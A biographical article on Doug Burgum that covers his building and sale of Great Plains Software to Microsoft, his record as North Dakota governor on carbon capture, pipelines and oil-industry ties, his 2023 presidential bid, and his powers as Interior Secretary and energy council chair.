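# Doug Burgum: software executive, governor and US Interior Secretary

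## Great Plains Software, Microsoft and technology investing, 1983–2016

Doug Burgum, born in 1956 in Arthur, North Dakota, is an American software executive and Republican politician. He joined Great Plains Software, an accounting-software company in Fargo, in 1983, became its president in 1984 and sold it to Microsoft in 2001. He then led Microsoft's business-management software, left the company in 2007 and worked as an investor and company chairman. He governed North Dakota from December 2016 to December 2024 and ran for the Republican presidential nomination in 2023. He became US Secretary of the Interior in February 2025 and also chairs the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House advisory body. The Interior Department manages most federal land and decides who may drill, mine or build on much of it. Burgum now bases his case for more power plants largely on data centers, which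 use very large amounts of electricity when they train and run AI models.

### How the business worked

Accounting software keeps a firm's books in a general ledger, the master record of what the business earns, spends, owns and owes. Other modules handle customers' unpaid bills, suppliers' invoices, payroll and orders. For a small firm, much of the benefit is that staff enter each piece of information only once. Great Plains Software's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1997), the draft prospectus for its share offering, gives the example of SBS Corporation, a supplier to banks with about 40 employees. SBS staff used to write sales quotes in a word processor, then retype the details as the sale moved on to an order and a bill. Dynamics, one of Great Plains' main products, carried the details from the quote through to the invoice.

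Great Plains aimed at businesses with revenue between $1 million and $250 million a year, and later raised the upper limit to $500 million. These firms had small computing budgets but needed systems they could adapt. According to Great Plains Software's *Form 10-K* (2000), its annual report, the company's main rivals in accounting were Epicor, Sage and Navision, and it competed only occasionally with Oracle and SAP, which sold mostly to large enterprises. In CRN's *Burgum Reflects On His Past And MBS' Future*, Burgum recalls that the brochure at his first Comdex, a computer trade show, included 63 other companies with the same business plan.

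Great Plains was more distinctive in how it distributed its software. It sold only through independent resellers, consultants and accountants, which it called partners. CRN described many of them as mom-and-pop shops. By 2000 there were about 2,000. Partners found customers, installed and adapted the software, and trained the customers' staff. Some also wrote their own add-on programs. The Taylor Group, a reseller in the northeastern United States, grew from one person in 1987 to 36 employees at the end of 1996, and drew its revenue equally from Great Plains products, its own add-ons and services. It had stopped offering competing products about five years earlier. Partners were customers' main source of support, but Great Plains also sold telephone support plans with guaranteed response times as short as half an hour. In April 1997, 126 of its 546 staff worked in service and support.

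This arrangement also made Fargo a workable place for a software company, since a customer in San Diego could deal with a reseller in San Diego. Burgum has said he built the company in Fargo because of North Dakota State University, where he took his first degree. The university, which is in the city, trained engineers, and Great Plains hired them. Jodi Uecker-Rust, who graduated in industrial engineering in 1983, joined a year later and rose to chief operating officer. The excerpts in North Dakota State University's *Doug Burgum* include his remark that "ideas are not limited by geography." But geography did limit recruitment. The company told investors in 2000 that it sometimes had difficulty finding qualified candidates, particularly in the places where it wanted them. By then it also had development offices in Britain, Germany and the Philippines.

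### Who owned Great Plains

Joseph Larson founded Great Plains in 1981, though people often take Burgum for the founder. Burgum, then a consultant at McKinsey & Company in Chicago, joined as an investor and vice president in March 1983, when the firm had about 15 employees. He raised the money by mortgaging $250,000 of farmland, and his initial stake was about 2.5 percent. If all $250,000 had gone into that stake, the company would have been worth $10 million, which seems high for a business of that size; some of the money may have gone into the larger purchase that followed. In 1984 Burgum led a group of investors, including relatives, that bought control from Larson, who kept a minority interest. Burgum became president in March 1984, chief executive in 1991 and chairman in 1996.

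Burgum ran Great Plains, but as late as June 1994 most of its common stock belonged to the Arthur Companies, the Burgum family's agricultural business, whose chairman was his cousin Frederick. In the year to May 1994, its worst full financial year between 1992 and 2000, Great Plains lost $10.3 million on revenue of $29.1 million after spending $10.7 million on software development. During this period the company owed $940,000 in loans to Burgum, his brother Bradley, Frederick and another family director, Katherine Burgum. Investment partnerships run by Goldman Sachs then invested about $8.3 million during 1994 and took a seat on the board. In the same year Burgum exchanged his entire interest in the Arthur Companies for a block of Great Plains preferred shares.

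By May 1997 Doug Burgum held 19.5 percent of Great Plains and Frederick held 24.7 percent. Four shareholders named Burgum together held about 54 percent. The company went public that June by selling three million new shares, so the proceeds went to Great Plains rather than the family. Tech Monitor reported that the shares closed their first day of trading up 102.3 percent at $32.375, which implies an issue price of $16 and about $48 million raised before fees. The new shares reduced Doug Burgum's stake to roughly 15 percent.

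Great Plains' financial accounts, in its 1997 prospectus and Microsoft's *Form S-4 Registration Statement* (2001) for the later merger, differ from the $300 million in annual sales that secondary sources often report. Some of those sources date the figure to the time of the share offering.

| Year to May 31 | Revenue ($ million) | Net profit or loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 21.2 | −0.4 |
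| 1993 | 28.9 | 0.9 |
| 1994 | 29.1 | −10.3 |
| 1995 | 37.9 | 0.1 |
| 1996 | 42.3 | 7.5 |
| 1997 | 57.1 | 3.6 |
| 1998 | 85.7 | 4.4 |
| 1999 | 134.9 | 12.8 |
| 2000 | 194.9 | 5.4 |
| Six months to November 2000 | 142.6 | −33.1 |

The $300 million is an annual rate. Revenue in the quarter to November 2000 was $75.5 million, and four such quarters would make $302 million, but Great Plains never reported a full year at that level as an independent company. (The 1996 profit also flatters the business, since $4.1 million of it was a one-time tax benefit.)

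Much of Great Plains' late growth came from buying other companies. In the first half of 2000 alone it acquired RealWorld, FRx and Solomon Software, along with firms in Britain and Germany. Its staff grew from 546 in April 1997 to 1,775 in May 2000, and passed 2,000 that summer. The losses of late 2000 came mainly from writing down the cost of these purchases, but underlying profit had also stopped growing by the time Burgum was selling the company. Without those write-downs, Great Plains would have earned $4.2 million in the quarter to November 2000, down from $4.6 million a year earlier, although revenue had risen by almost 60 percent.

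### The sale to Microsoft

In June 2000 David Vaskevitch, who was setting up a business-applications division at Microsoft, proposed buying Great Plains, which had built its products on Microsoft's systems for years. On June 20 Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive and a friend of Burgum's from Stanford's business school, called Burgum to discuss the idea. Over the summer, teams from the two companies compared goals and working habits and considered a closer partnership that would have left Great Plains independent. Formal negotiations followed in the autumn. Microsoft announced the agreement on December 21 (Microsoft, 2000) and the completion of the deal, valued at about $1.1 billion in stock, on April 5, 2001 (Microsoft, 2001).

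Microsoft exchanged 1.1 of its shares for each Great Plains share. At the closing prices on the day before the announcement, this valued a Great Plains share at $45.65, a 29.3 percent premium over its market price of $35.31. Goldman Sachs, which had invested in Great Plains in 1994, advised the board that the terms were fair, for a fee of $8 million to $11 million payable on a sale. There was no auction. The board did not ask Goldman to look for other buyers, and Goldman had only a limited discussion with one other interested party.

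Burgum has put his own stake at the time of the sale at 10 percent, which would be $110 million of a $1.1 billion price. The merger filing lists a smaller stake of 1,625,602 shares, or 8.0 percent, even counting stock held by members of his household and 25,033 options. Frederick Burgum held a larger stake, 12.1 percent. Doug Burgum's holding converted into 1,788,162 Microsoft shares, worth about $74 million at Microsoft's pre-announcement price of $41.50. Eight percent of $1.1 billion would be $88 million, but the headline price also covered employees' stock options, which the percentage mostly left out. At Great Plains' stock price of around $67 on February 1, 2001, his holding was worth about $109 million.

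Under a separate agreement, Burgum had to hold part of his new Microsoft stock until the fourth anniversary of the merger. Leaving before the second anniversary would add another year, which gave him a strong reason to stay.

### Microsoft Business Solutions

Ballmer wanted new markets because sales of personal computers were slowing. eWeek's *Ballmers Three Amigos* reported that Microsoft hoped to build Great Plains into a business with more than $500 million in annual sales within a few years. Microsoft had no comparable product for mid-sized firms and also wanted the partner network. Burgum became a senior vice president and stayed in Fargo with his management team. The North Dakota governor's office has called the purchase Microsoft's largest up to that time, but in an interview with Burgum that October, Microsoft (2001) said only that it was the largest by number of people.

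In July 2001 Microsoft combined Great Plains with bCentral, its online service for small businesses, to form the division that became Microsoft Business Solutions. In the October interview, Burgum said customers would be able to use software on their own machines alongside services over the internet, because many small firms would not yet trust an outside host with their most important systems. Microsoft would also build a common set of programming tools, based on its .NET technology, that both the division and outside developers could use to write applications. A simpler accounting product for the smallest firms was due that November, and all sales would continue to go through partners. Acquisitions remained part of the strategy, and in 2002 Microsoft bought Navision, the Danish company that Great Plains had named as a main rival two years earlier.

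Directions on Microsoft (2001), a research firm that follows the company, judged that the acquisition would put Microsoft in competition with some of its allies, the many software companies that wrote business programs for its systems. The firm judged that the deal would also open opportunities for resellers and developers of industry-specific software.

Burgum reported after six months that the group was meeting its financial goals and losing very few staff. Directions on Microsoft's *Burgum to Relinquish MBS Top Spot* (2005) later summed up his tenure as "several years of middling financial results", followed by 18 months of strategic overhauls and changes in senior leadership. Although this is an analyst's summary rather than a set of accounts, it deserves more weight than Burgum's own early report because it comes from specialists with no evident stake in the matter. The $500 million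 goal is also a weak test of his management, because Great Plains was already selling at a rate of $300 million a year when Microsoft bought it, and each further acquisition brought the target closer without any improvement in the underlying business.

Burgum did better at keeping the partners. Long-standing resellers told CRN that he and the remaining "Fargonauts" had given Microsoft credibility in business applications. Attendance at the division's customer conference grew from 107 customers at the first event to about 7,000. The product line continued after he left, and Microsoft still uses the Dynamics name, which it adopted for the whole family in 2005.

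In November 2005 Microsoft announced that Burgum would become chairman of the division, a new title with largely unspecified duties, once it had found someone to run operations. In September 2006 he said he would leave Microsoft, and he had left by the end of 2007. Darrow (2016), in *This State Could Benefit from a Former Microsoft Exec's Tech Smarts*, named Satya Nadella, now Microsoft's chief executive, as Burgum's "appointed successor". This is plausible, but Nadella did not simply step in when Burgum changed titles, since CRN's report from a conference held after the 2005 announcement described the successor as still undetermined. Darrow's article is a profile based on an interview with Burgum ten years after the event, so it is weak evidence for more specific claims, such as that Burgum picked Nadella.

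### Investor and chairman

Burgum started his property business before he left Microsoft. According to *Doug Burgum*, an official profile from the North Dakota Office of the Governor, his 2000 renovation of the Northern School Supply building in downtown Fargo led to North Dakota State University's downtown campus. In 2006 he founded Kilbourne Group to do similar work on a larger scale, restoring old buildings and building new mixed-use ones. Its most visible project, a tower that Burgum began planning in 2013, opened in 2020. Kilbourne also pressed for a downtown convention center, which would have brought visitors to the district where it owned property.

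In 2008 Burgum co-founded Arthur Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in young companies, and served as its chairman. It began with a $20 million fund and invested in software, life sciences and clean technology, mostly in North Dakota and Minnesota. By 2013 it had expanded to Nebraska, Missouri, Arizona and Iowa. It later concentrated on software. Its funds now hold much of Burgum's wealth, including his interests in AI companies.

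He also chaired the boards of two much larger software companies. SuccessFactors sold personnel-management software over the internet, and the German company SAP bought it in 2011 for $3.4 billion in cash. Atlassian, an Australian maker of tools for software teams, went public in December 2015 with Burgum as chairman. Because a chairman oversees management and does not usually run operations, the growth of these two firms is weaker evidence of his abilities as an executive than Great Plains is. He was still Atlassian's chairman in January 2016, when he entered the race for governor and told Darrow that he liked the governor's job because "it's a CEO position".

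## Governor of North Dakota and candidate for president, 2016–2024

Burgum started the 2016 race for governor far behind. In a February poll of 369 likely Republican primary voters, 59 percent chose Wayne Stenehjem, the state's long-serving attorney general, and 10 percent chose Burgum. Delegates at the party's April convention endorsed Stenehjem on the second ballot, and Burgum came third with 157 of 1,598 votes.

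But the June primary, not the endorsement, settles the nomination, and Democrats can vote in it because North Dakota has no voter registration. Burgum had said from the start that he meant to win the primary, as Prairie Public's *Burgum defeats Stenehjem in GOP Governor primary* (2016) noted, and he kept campaigning. He won 59.5 percent to 38.6. If the February poll was accurate, he either won over nearly all the undecided voters and about a third of Stenehjem's supporters or brought in people the pollster had not counted as likely voters.

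The timing helped Burgum because North Dakota's oil boom had ended, and the contest centered on who was qualified to lead the state as oil revenue fell, according to Associated Press' *Doug Burgum wins GOP primary for North Dakota governor*. He ran as an outsider, embraced Donald Trump and attacked "runaway spending" by a "good old boys' club", as quoted in Governing's *Political Novice Pulls Off Stunning Upset*. Daily Kos' *How complacency oil and Democrats dealt the GOP establishment a huge defeat*, an article on a partisan Democratic site, reported that he badly outspent Stenehjem, largely with his own money. Stenehjem's advertisements claimed that Burgum would "say or pay anything to become governor" (Fortune, 2016). The oil and gas lobby did not back Burgum, and he called its money a conflict of interest, according to a later news report republished by Saving Seafood (2025).

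Burgum was strongly favored in the general election because North Dakota had not elected a Democratic governor since 1988. He won 76.5 percent of the vote, and the Democrat, Marvin Nelson, won 19.4 percent. Burgum won again in 2020 with over 65 percent.

Fellow Republicans controlled the legislature, but some opposed Burgum's spending and policy goals. He gave more than $3 million in 2020 and more than $1.2 million in 2022 to a political action committee that campaigned against some of these legislators in primaries. MacPherson reported in *ND governor targets fellow Republicans to mixed results* that one of Burgum's main opponents lost in 2022 while others survived.

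### Cybersecurity, taxes and data centers

The governor of North Dakota signs or vetoes bills and appoints much of the executive branch. The governor also chairs the Industrial Commission, a three-member board that regulates oil and gas, issues permits for underground carbon dioxide storage and approves energy loans from the state-owned Bank of North Dakota.

Burgum's software background shows most clearly in his work on cybersecurity. In 2019 he signed a law creating a central operations center, run by the state's information technology department, to protect a network with more than 250,000 users in some 400 state and local bodies. Centralizing makes sense on a shared network, since an intruder who gets in through a small school district may be able to reach other systems. The department also started a center through which several states share information about threats. In 2023 Burgum signed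 a law that made North Dakota the first state to require cybersecurity teaching for all pupils from kindergarten through high school. These measures changed who was responsible for security and what schools taught, but those changes are not evidence that attackers succeeded less often.

Burgum exempted Social Security benefits from state income tax in 2021 and signed more than $500 million in tax relief in 2023. The 2023 package included $157 million in property tax relief. About two-thirds of that paid for a credit of up to $500 on a homeowner's main residence, and the rest expanded an existing credit for homeowners aged 65 and older. He also ended a "trigger" tax on oil production to attract more drilling investment, and approved $66 million to make child care cheaper and easier to find so more parents could work.

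In 2022 Burgum courted Bitzero, which CoinDesk's *Kevin O'Leary-Backed Bitcoin Miner to Locate HQ in North Dakota* (2022) described as a bitcoin miner, a business that runs computers to earn cryptocurrency. Bitzero said it would put its North American headquarters in the state, with 15 to 20 staff, and spend $400 million to $500 million building 200 megawatts of data centers within two to three years. In the announcement from the North Dakota Governor's Office, Burgum promoted the state as a place for "clean energy data centers", and the company said his climate goal was one reason it was coming. A month later Bitzero agreed to buy an abandoned Cold War missile-defense site at Nekoma, where the North Dakota Governor's Office (2022) reported an expected investment of $500 million.

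The result so far is much smaller. Data Center Map's *Bitzero Nekoma*, an undated directory entry, lists the site's operating load as 2.5 megawatts, a little over 1 percent of the 200 megawatts, with another 30 megawatts ready for rapid deployment. Bitzero was only one of the developers interested in North Dakota, so its shortfall is weak evidence about the state's industry as a whole, but it is a reason to treat the investment totals in Burgum's announcements as hopes.

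In 2023 Burgum also signed many bills on social issues, including near-total bans on abortion and on gender-affirming medical care for minors. Many of the bills on transgender people had passed with veto-proof majorities. During his 2016 campaign, Burgum had said that women were "unsafe" before *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion nationally. He later said his view had evolved and that each state should set its own abortion law.

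### The carbon-neutral goal

On May 12, 2021, Burgum asked an audience of oil executives to help make North Dakota carbon neutral by 2030, meaning that the state would store or absorb as much carbon dioxide as it emitted. He ruled out compulsion, saying, "The only way we'll achieve this goal is through innovation" (KVRR, *Burgum wants to make North Dakota carbon-neutral by 2030*). The North Dakota Governor's Office (2021) listed the means as capturing carbon at a coal plant, storing carbon from ethanol plants, injecting carbon into oil fields and keeping more of it in farm soils.

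Most of this depends on carbon capture and storage. A plant separates carbon dioxide from its other exhaust gases, compresses it until it is nearly as dense as a liquid, and pipes it to a well that carries it deep underground into porous rock. There it fills tiny cavities called pore space, under a layer of rock that it cannot easily pass through. Capture is simplest at ethanol plants, because fermentation gives off almost pure carbon dioxide. At a coal plant the gas is heavily diluted with nitrogen, so separating it costs far more. Companies do this largely for a federal tax credit, now $85 a ton.

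Western North Dakota has rock suitable for storing carbon dioxide, which let Burgum support both oil and a climate target. State emissions totals normally count fuel where it is burned, so most of the carbon in exported North Dakota oil would not count against the goal. The state could also store carbon dioxide from elsewhere. Ethanol's carbon comes from corn, which took it out of the air, so burying it can reasonably count as a removal. But Iowa, where much of the corn grows, would have at least as good a claim to the credit.

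Burgum went further in an interview with Prairie Public (2021). In enhanced oil recovery, companies inject carbon dioxide into aging fields to push out more oil, and he said this puts more carbon into the ground than burning the oil releases. That can be true, depending on the field. Burning a barrel of oil releases a little over 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide, so the operator has to leave more than that underground for every extra barrel, and it has to be carbon dioxide that would otherwise have reached the air.

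In *ND Governor's Carbon Goals Met With Mixed Response* (Moen, 2021), Curt Stofferahn of the Dakota Resource Council, a local environmental group, said it took courage for Burgum to tell oil executives that climate change was a threat. But he called Burgum's method, capturing carbon and injecting it underground, "untested". That was a fair criticism of the plan to capture carbon from coal plants at an affordable price, but too strong for injection, which oil companies had practiced for decades.

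Later in 2021 Burgum told the state's petroleum council that the goal had set off $25 billion in private investment. That October he described the same interest to regulators as a surge of "potential for large deals", according to Prairie Public (2021). A speech transcript from the North Dakota Governor's Office gives a lower figure as of early 2022, a little over $7 billion in energy announcements and transactions during the previous year, which included plans as well as completed deals. The $25 billion seems to have counted projects under discussion, and two of the most prominent carbon projects have since shrunk or moved.

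Project Tundra is a plan by the Minnkota Power Cooperative to capture carbon at a coal-fired power station near the town of Center. Burgum's administration supported it heavily. The North Dakota Governor's Office reported that the Industrial Commission under him approved loans of $100 million and $150 million, and the federal government added a $350 million grant. But as Burgum was leaving office, Minnkota put off its decision again and lost a key sponsor (Anchondo, 2024, *$2B North Dakota CCS project delayed as energy company exits*).

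In August 2026 the commission, now under Governor Kelly Armstrong, approved $205 million in loans to Minnkota and a new partner, and Minnkota expects to decide in 2027 whether to build Tundra. According to *North Dakota approves loans for carbon capture at coal plant* (Beach, 2026), the state had earlier set money aside for the project but had not approved loans, which conflicts with the Burgum administration's account. The estimated cost has fallen from about $3 billion to $1.7 billion. At the planned 5 million tons a year, the tax credit would bring in $425 million annually, so four years of credits would equal the construction cost, ignoring operating expenses. The developers now emphasize selling the captured carbon dioxide to oil fields more than they did before.

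Even if completed, Project Tundra would capture only about 6 percent of the roughly 85 million tons the state emitted in 2019. In July 2025 the state presented a nonbinding draft climate plan. Mass Transit's *North Dakota climate plan being finalized in different world*, a reprint from the Bismarck Tribune, reported that full use of every measure in the plan would cut emissions by 80 percent by 2050, while without new efforts they would stay about level. The state's planners therefore expect North Dakota to fall short of carbon neutrality in 2050, two decades after Burgum's target date, even if everything goes well. Burgum has since moved away from the "all-of-the-above" energy policy he favored as governor.

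### Pipelines and private land

The other large project was a carbon dioxide pipeline. Summit Carbon Solutions, an Iowa company, planned to collect the gas from 31 ethanol plants in five states and pipe it about 2,000 miles to central North Dakota. In 2022 Burgum helped announce that Continental Resources, the oil company founded by Harold Hamm, would put $250 million into the $4.5 billion project, according to the North Dakota Governor's Office.

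Summit needed strips of land for the pipeline, and many farmers feared it would get them by eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for payment. It also needed the pore space beneath other people's land. A 2009 state law lets the Industrial Commission authorize storage there without every owner's consent. In 2019 the legislature went further and excluded pore space from the legal definition of land, let oil companies use it for their operations, and prohibited surface owners from asking for payment. Burgum backed the 2019 bill, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence in government.

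The courts have mostly sided with landowners. The North Dakota Supreme Court struck down the 2019 law in 2022. District judges then found the 2009 law unconstitutional in December 2025 and again in early 2026, when Judge Jackson Lofgren also voided Summit's storage permits. Lofgren ruled that the law did not guarantee just compensation set by a jury. North Dakota Monitor's *Courts order North Dakota to pay landowners' legal fees in two lawsuits* (2026) reported that the state may have to pay nearly $975,000 for its opponents' legal costs in the three cases. The state and Summit are appealing. Burgum's climate goal relied on the 2009 law, though he did not write it. Lofgren found that a reasonable reading of the 2022 decision should have alerted the state to the problem.

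South Dakota, which lay on the pipeline's route, prohibited eminent domain for carbon pipelines in March 2025 and refused Summit a permit the next month, according to DTN's *CO2 Pipeline Changes Spark Iowa Fight* (2026). Anchondo's *Summit reroutes its stalled Midwest carbon pipeline project* (2026) reported that Summit moved its planned storage site to Wyoming in May 2026. Summit has since given up two of its three North Dakota storage areas but wants to keep the third, where it says it holds about 98 percent of the rights it needs.

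Summit also still has the route permit that North Dakota's Public Service Commission granted in November 2024. In October 2026 Lofgren left the permit in place but told the commission to reconsider several points, including local rules on how far a pipeline must be from homes and whether the route would harm public welfare. The landowners' side said the commission must now consider safety, which it had treated as a federal matter, according to North Dakota Monitor's *Summit pipeline ruling in North Dakota called a win for local control* (2026).

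Burgum had dismissed the safety fears. Moderating a panel in Oklahoma in September 2023, he compared 40,000 highway deaths a year with none in the history of carbon dioxide pipelines, and blamed "misinformation". The pipeline figure was correct, but a rupture near Satartia, Mississippi, in February 2020 had sent 45 people to the hospital. According to *PUBLIC RECORDS*, a Public Domain investigation based on documents from Burgum's office, nobody on the panel mentioned the rupture, although the head of the company that owned the pipeline was there. Burgum conceded more on eminent domain. When opponents confronted him at a rally in Iowa during his presidential campaign, he said he strongly opposed it, but he still defended carbon capture as good for the economy and the environment.

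### Harold Hamm

Hamm hosted the Oklahoma conference, and his staff had sent Burgum a list of questions for the panelists. Burgum asked several of them in his own words. Hamm is a billionaire who made much of his fortune in North Dakota's Bakken oil field, where Continental was among the pioneers of shale drilling. He gave to both of Burgum's campaigns for governor, donated $50 million toward a Theodore Roosevelt library that Burgum championed, and in April 2023 got a place on the governor's schedule the same day he asked for one. That summer Continental gave $250,000 to a political action committee supporting Burgum for president.

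Burgum also had a direct financial tie to Continental. His family leased the company about 200 acres of farmland for drilling, which he did not disclose as governor. The lease became public under the stricter federal rules for presidential candidates, in a filing that showed royalties of up to $50,000. Meanwhile, he chaired the Industrial Commission, where Associated Press' *Big Oil wants a lot from Trump* counted about a dozen or more of his votes with outcomes favorable to Continental.

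Burgum's spokesman, Rob Lockwood, replied that tens of thousands of families and mineral owners have similar leases and that this one began many years before Burgum took office. He described Burgum's meetings with executives as part of building the state's economy. Burgum has praised Hamm for having "changed North Dakota and our nation". Sarah Vogel, a Democrat who once sat on the same commission, told the Associated Press that Burgum had "a promoter's mindset" rather than a regulator's.

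Both accounts can be true. Continental would have come before the commission often, since it was the largest oil and gas leaseholder in the state, and a count of favorable votes means little without the unfavorable ones and the positions of the other two members. The royalties were also small for a man of Burgum's wealth. Hamm's political money and Continental's stake in the Summit pipeline matter more, because they tied Burgum's national ambitions and his climate policy to a company he regulated. This doesn't prove that he changed a decision for Hamm's benefit, but it does show a conflict of interest that voters should have known about, especially since Burgum himself had called oil-lobby money a conflict of interest in 2016.

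### The presidential campaign

Burgum announced his run for president on June 7, 2023, with an article in *The Wall Street Journal* and a rally in Fargo. Few voters outside North Dakota knew him, and he usually polled at about 1 percent or less nationally. He put more than $10 million of his own money into the campaign in its first weeks and, according to early reports, spent more on advertisements than any other candidate.

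The Republican National Committee required candidates in the first debate to have at least 40,000 individual donors and 1 percent support in several polls. On July 10 Burgum began offering a $20 gift card to anyone who gave at least $1. Reaching 40,000 donors this way would cost about $800,000, much less than he was spending on advertising. His spokesman acknowledged that the offer was meant to help him qualify. Some people on social media joked that they had sent Burgum a dollar and given the $20 to Joe Biden. Federal election officials did not say whether the offer was legal. It worked, and Burgum took part in the August debate in Milwaukee and the second debate on September 27.

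He tried to keep the campaign focused on energy, the economy and national security, and said a president should not focus on culture-war issues. He opposed a national abortion ban, though he had signed a state ban in North Dakota. In Milwaukee he called China the country's "number one threat" and proposed putting anti-ship missiles in Taiwan. He also said the United States was in a cold war with China, and argued that producing more energy at home was key to resisting both China and Russia.

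In October Burgum had to return to Bismarck for a three-day special session of the legislature. The state Supreme Court had struck down a budget bill for covering more than one subject, and legislators needed to pass its contents again as 14 separate bills. The larger problem was the November debate in Miami, for which the party now required 70,000 donors and 4 percent in the polls. Burgum did not qualify, and he withdrew on December 4, blaming the party's criteria. Such rules do favor candidates who are already famous, but 4 percent was not a high bar after months of heavy advertising had given voters in the early states plenty of chances to notice him.

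### Trump's 2024 campaign

During his own run, Burgum said he would not accept the vice presidency or a cabinet post. He endorsed Trump just before the Iowa caucuses in January 2024, then announced on January 22 that he would not seek a third term as governor. He backed his lieutenant governor, Tammy Miller, as his successor, but she lost the Republican primary to Armstrong.

Burgum became the Trump campaign's main adviser on energy policy and held fundraisers. Axios reported that the campaign sent him to more events than anyone else on the list of possible running mates. He also knew the oil executives whose money Trump wanted. In the spring of 2024, at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida home, Trump asked a group of them to raise $1 billion and promised to reverse environmental rules. Hamm organized the meeting, according to the Revolving Door Project, and Politico, as quoted by the advocacy group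 Accountable.US, reported that Burgum "played an influential role" there. On May 15 Burgum gave a dinner for Bakken executives at the governor's residence. The program, *Burgum dinner for Bakken CEOs on May 15 2024*, lists Hamm and Chris Wright among the speakers. Wright was then head of the oilfield company Liberty Energy and later became Trump's energy secretary.

By then Trump had named Burgum as one of four remaining contenders for vice president, with Senators Marco Rubio, Tim Scott and JD Vance. Hamm lobbied for Burgum. People inside the campaign later said Trump had been leaning toward Burgum until Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump argued for Vance, though accounts of private conversations are hard to check. Trump chose Vance in July. Burgum kept advising the campaign on energy, and in November, after winning the election, Trump picked him for Interior Secretary.

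## Interior Secretary and chairman of the National Energy Dominance Council

Trump announced Burgum's nomination on November 14, 2024, and also chose him to lead a new White House energy council. The Senate's energy committee held a hearing on January 16, 2025, and backed him 18 to 2. The full Senate confirmed him 79 to 18 on January 30. All 53 Republicans voted for him, along with 25 Democrats and an independent who caucuses with them, according to Ballotpedia's *Doug Burgum confirmed as secretary of the interior*.

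Republicans expected Burgum to cut regulations and speed up permits, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The two committee members who opposed him were Democrats Ron Wyden and Mazie Hirono. Wyden, the main author of federal tax credits for renewable energy, cited Trump's hostility to them, according to The Hill's *Senate confirms Burgum as Interior secretary*. He objected more to Trump than to Burgum, whom many Democrats considered one of the president's more acceptable choices. A year later, Brown and Aguilar Rosenthal (2026) argued in *Doug Burgum, the Regime Toady of Our Time* that he had dashed Democrats' hopes for him by adopting Trump's excesses. Their article is openly hostile, but Burgum's later decisions on wind power gave senators who remembered him as an "all-of-the-above" governor some reason for disappointment.

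Burgum has described public land as part of the nation's "balance sheet". That would make it an asset that should earn a return, set against a national debt of more than $36 trillion. The comparison makes sense for an oil field, which earns the Treasury money, but less sense for a national park or a river basin, where most of the value never reaches the Treasury. Federal law also limits what Burgum can do with the land. The Bureau of Land Management has to balance uses including grazing, recreation and wildlife, and the National Park Service has to leave parks unimpaired.

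### What each post lets him do

The Interior Department manages about a fifth of the country's land. It also manages all federally owned oil, gas and other minerals and much of the West's water supply, as Bloomberg Law's *Senate Confirms Trump Nominee Burgum as Interior Secretary* (2025) noted. To drill on federal land or seabed, a company normally bids for a lease at auction. The winner pays its bid up front, then an annual rent, and then a royalty, a share of the value of what it produces. It also needs permits for its wells. As secretary, Burgum can decide which areas to offer, within limits Congress sets, and issue orders that change how the department works. People and companies harmed by his decisions can challenge them in court.

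Burgum has much less formal power as chairman of the National Energy Dominance Council than as Interior Secretary. Trump created the Council on February 14, 2025, with Executive Order 14213, *Establishing the National Energy Dominance Council* (Federal Register, 2025). Section 1 sets the policy of making America "energy dominant" and lists resources for achieving this, including oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat and flowing water, but not wind or sunlight. Section 2 places the Council within the Executive Office of the President.

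Section 3 makes the Interior Secretary chairman and the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, vice chairman. It adds 17 officials, including the secretaries of State, Treasury and Defense, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency and the president's main policy advisers. The president can appoint more agency heads. The list does not include the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that regulates wholesale electricity markets.

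Burgum calls and runs the meetings in consultation with the office of the White House chief of staff, to which the Council reports. Section 4 of the order directs the Council to advise the president on producing more energy, improving the permit process and cooperating with private companies, and to recommend a National Energy Dominance Strategy with long-range goals. Trump also gave the Council 100 days, until May 25, 2025, to complete separate tasks, which included a plan to raise public awareness of energy issues, a review of the most critical energy markets, and advice on what each agency could do under existing law to increase production. The suggested actions were building gas pipelines to New England, California and Alaska, reopening closed power plants, and building small modular reactors, which are nuclear plants designed to be built largely in factories. The strategy had no deadline,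 and the order does not require the Council to publish any of its work.

Section 5 of the order requires agencies to provide the help and information that the chairman "shall reasonably request", as far as the law permits. Section 6 gives Burgum a standing seat on the National Security Council, where the president and senior officials discuss military and foreign policy. Section 7 leaves every department's legal authority intact and makes the order subject to available funding. Burgum can therefore ask the EPA for information but cannot order it to approve a power plant, and he has no authority over FERC. His influence as chairman depends on Trump's trust and on the cooperation of the members, who run most of the departments that would have to act on the Council's advice.

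Trump expanded Burgum's powers on September 8, 2026. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president allocate scarce materials and make private companies put contracts that serve national defense ahead of other orders. Presidents delegate most of this authority to cabinet members, and the Energy Secretary had held it for energy. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives it to the Interior Secretary too, and each can use it without the other's agreement. Burgum can also decide on his own that an energy program matters enough to national defense to justify using the law.

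This could add substantially to Interior's powers. Most of its other powers over energy stop at the edge of federal land and waters, but a priority order could make a private factory anywhere in the country deliver equipment to a favored energy project first. The order covers the forms of energy under each secretary's "purview" but doesn't define the term, so disputes are likely. If Burgum and Wright disagree about energy, the matter goes first to the Council, and also to the National Security Council if it involves military operations or defense infrastructure. Burgum and Wright, as chairman and vice chairman, would then lead the body settling their own dispute. This also gives the Council disputes to resolve, whereas the 2025 order only let it advise.

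### Faster reviews and more leasing

In his first two weeks as secretary, Burgum issued orders against Biden-era land protections and energy regulations, and carried out Trump's reversal of a ban on new drilling in much of the Atlantic, Pacific and Arctic oceans, according to *White House launches ‘energy dominance’ council to promote fossil fuels* (Richards, 2025). In April 2025 the department adopted emergency procedures for environmental reviews, using the national energy emergency that Trump had declared on his first day. Under these procedures, an ordinary assessment would take about 14 days, and a full environmental impact statement, which often takes two years or more, would take about 28. The department first used the procedures for a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah, which it reviewed in 11 days.

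Wind, solar and storage projects got no such help, because Trump's emergency declaration excluded them, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump’s Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) pointed out. Quick reviews also create a risk for the projects they favor, because officials have less time to find problems, and a court that finds a serious omission can send the whole approval back.

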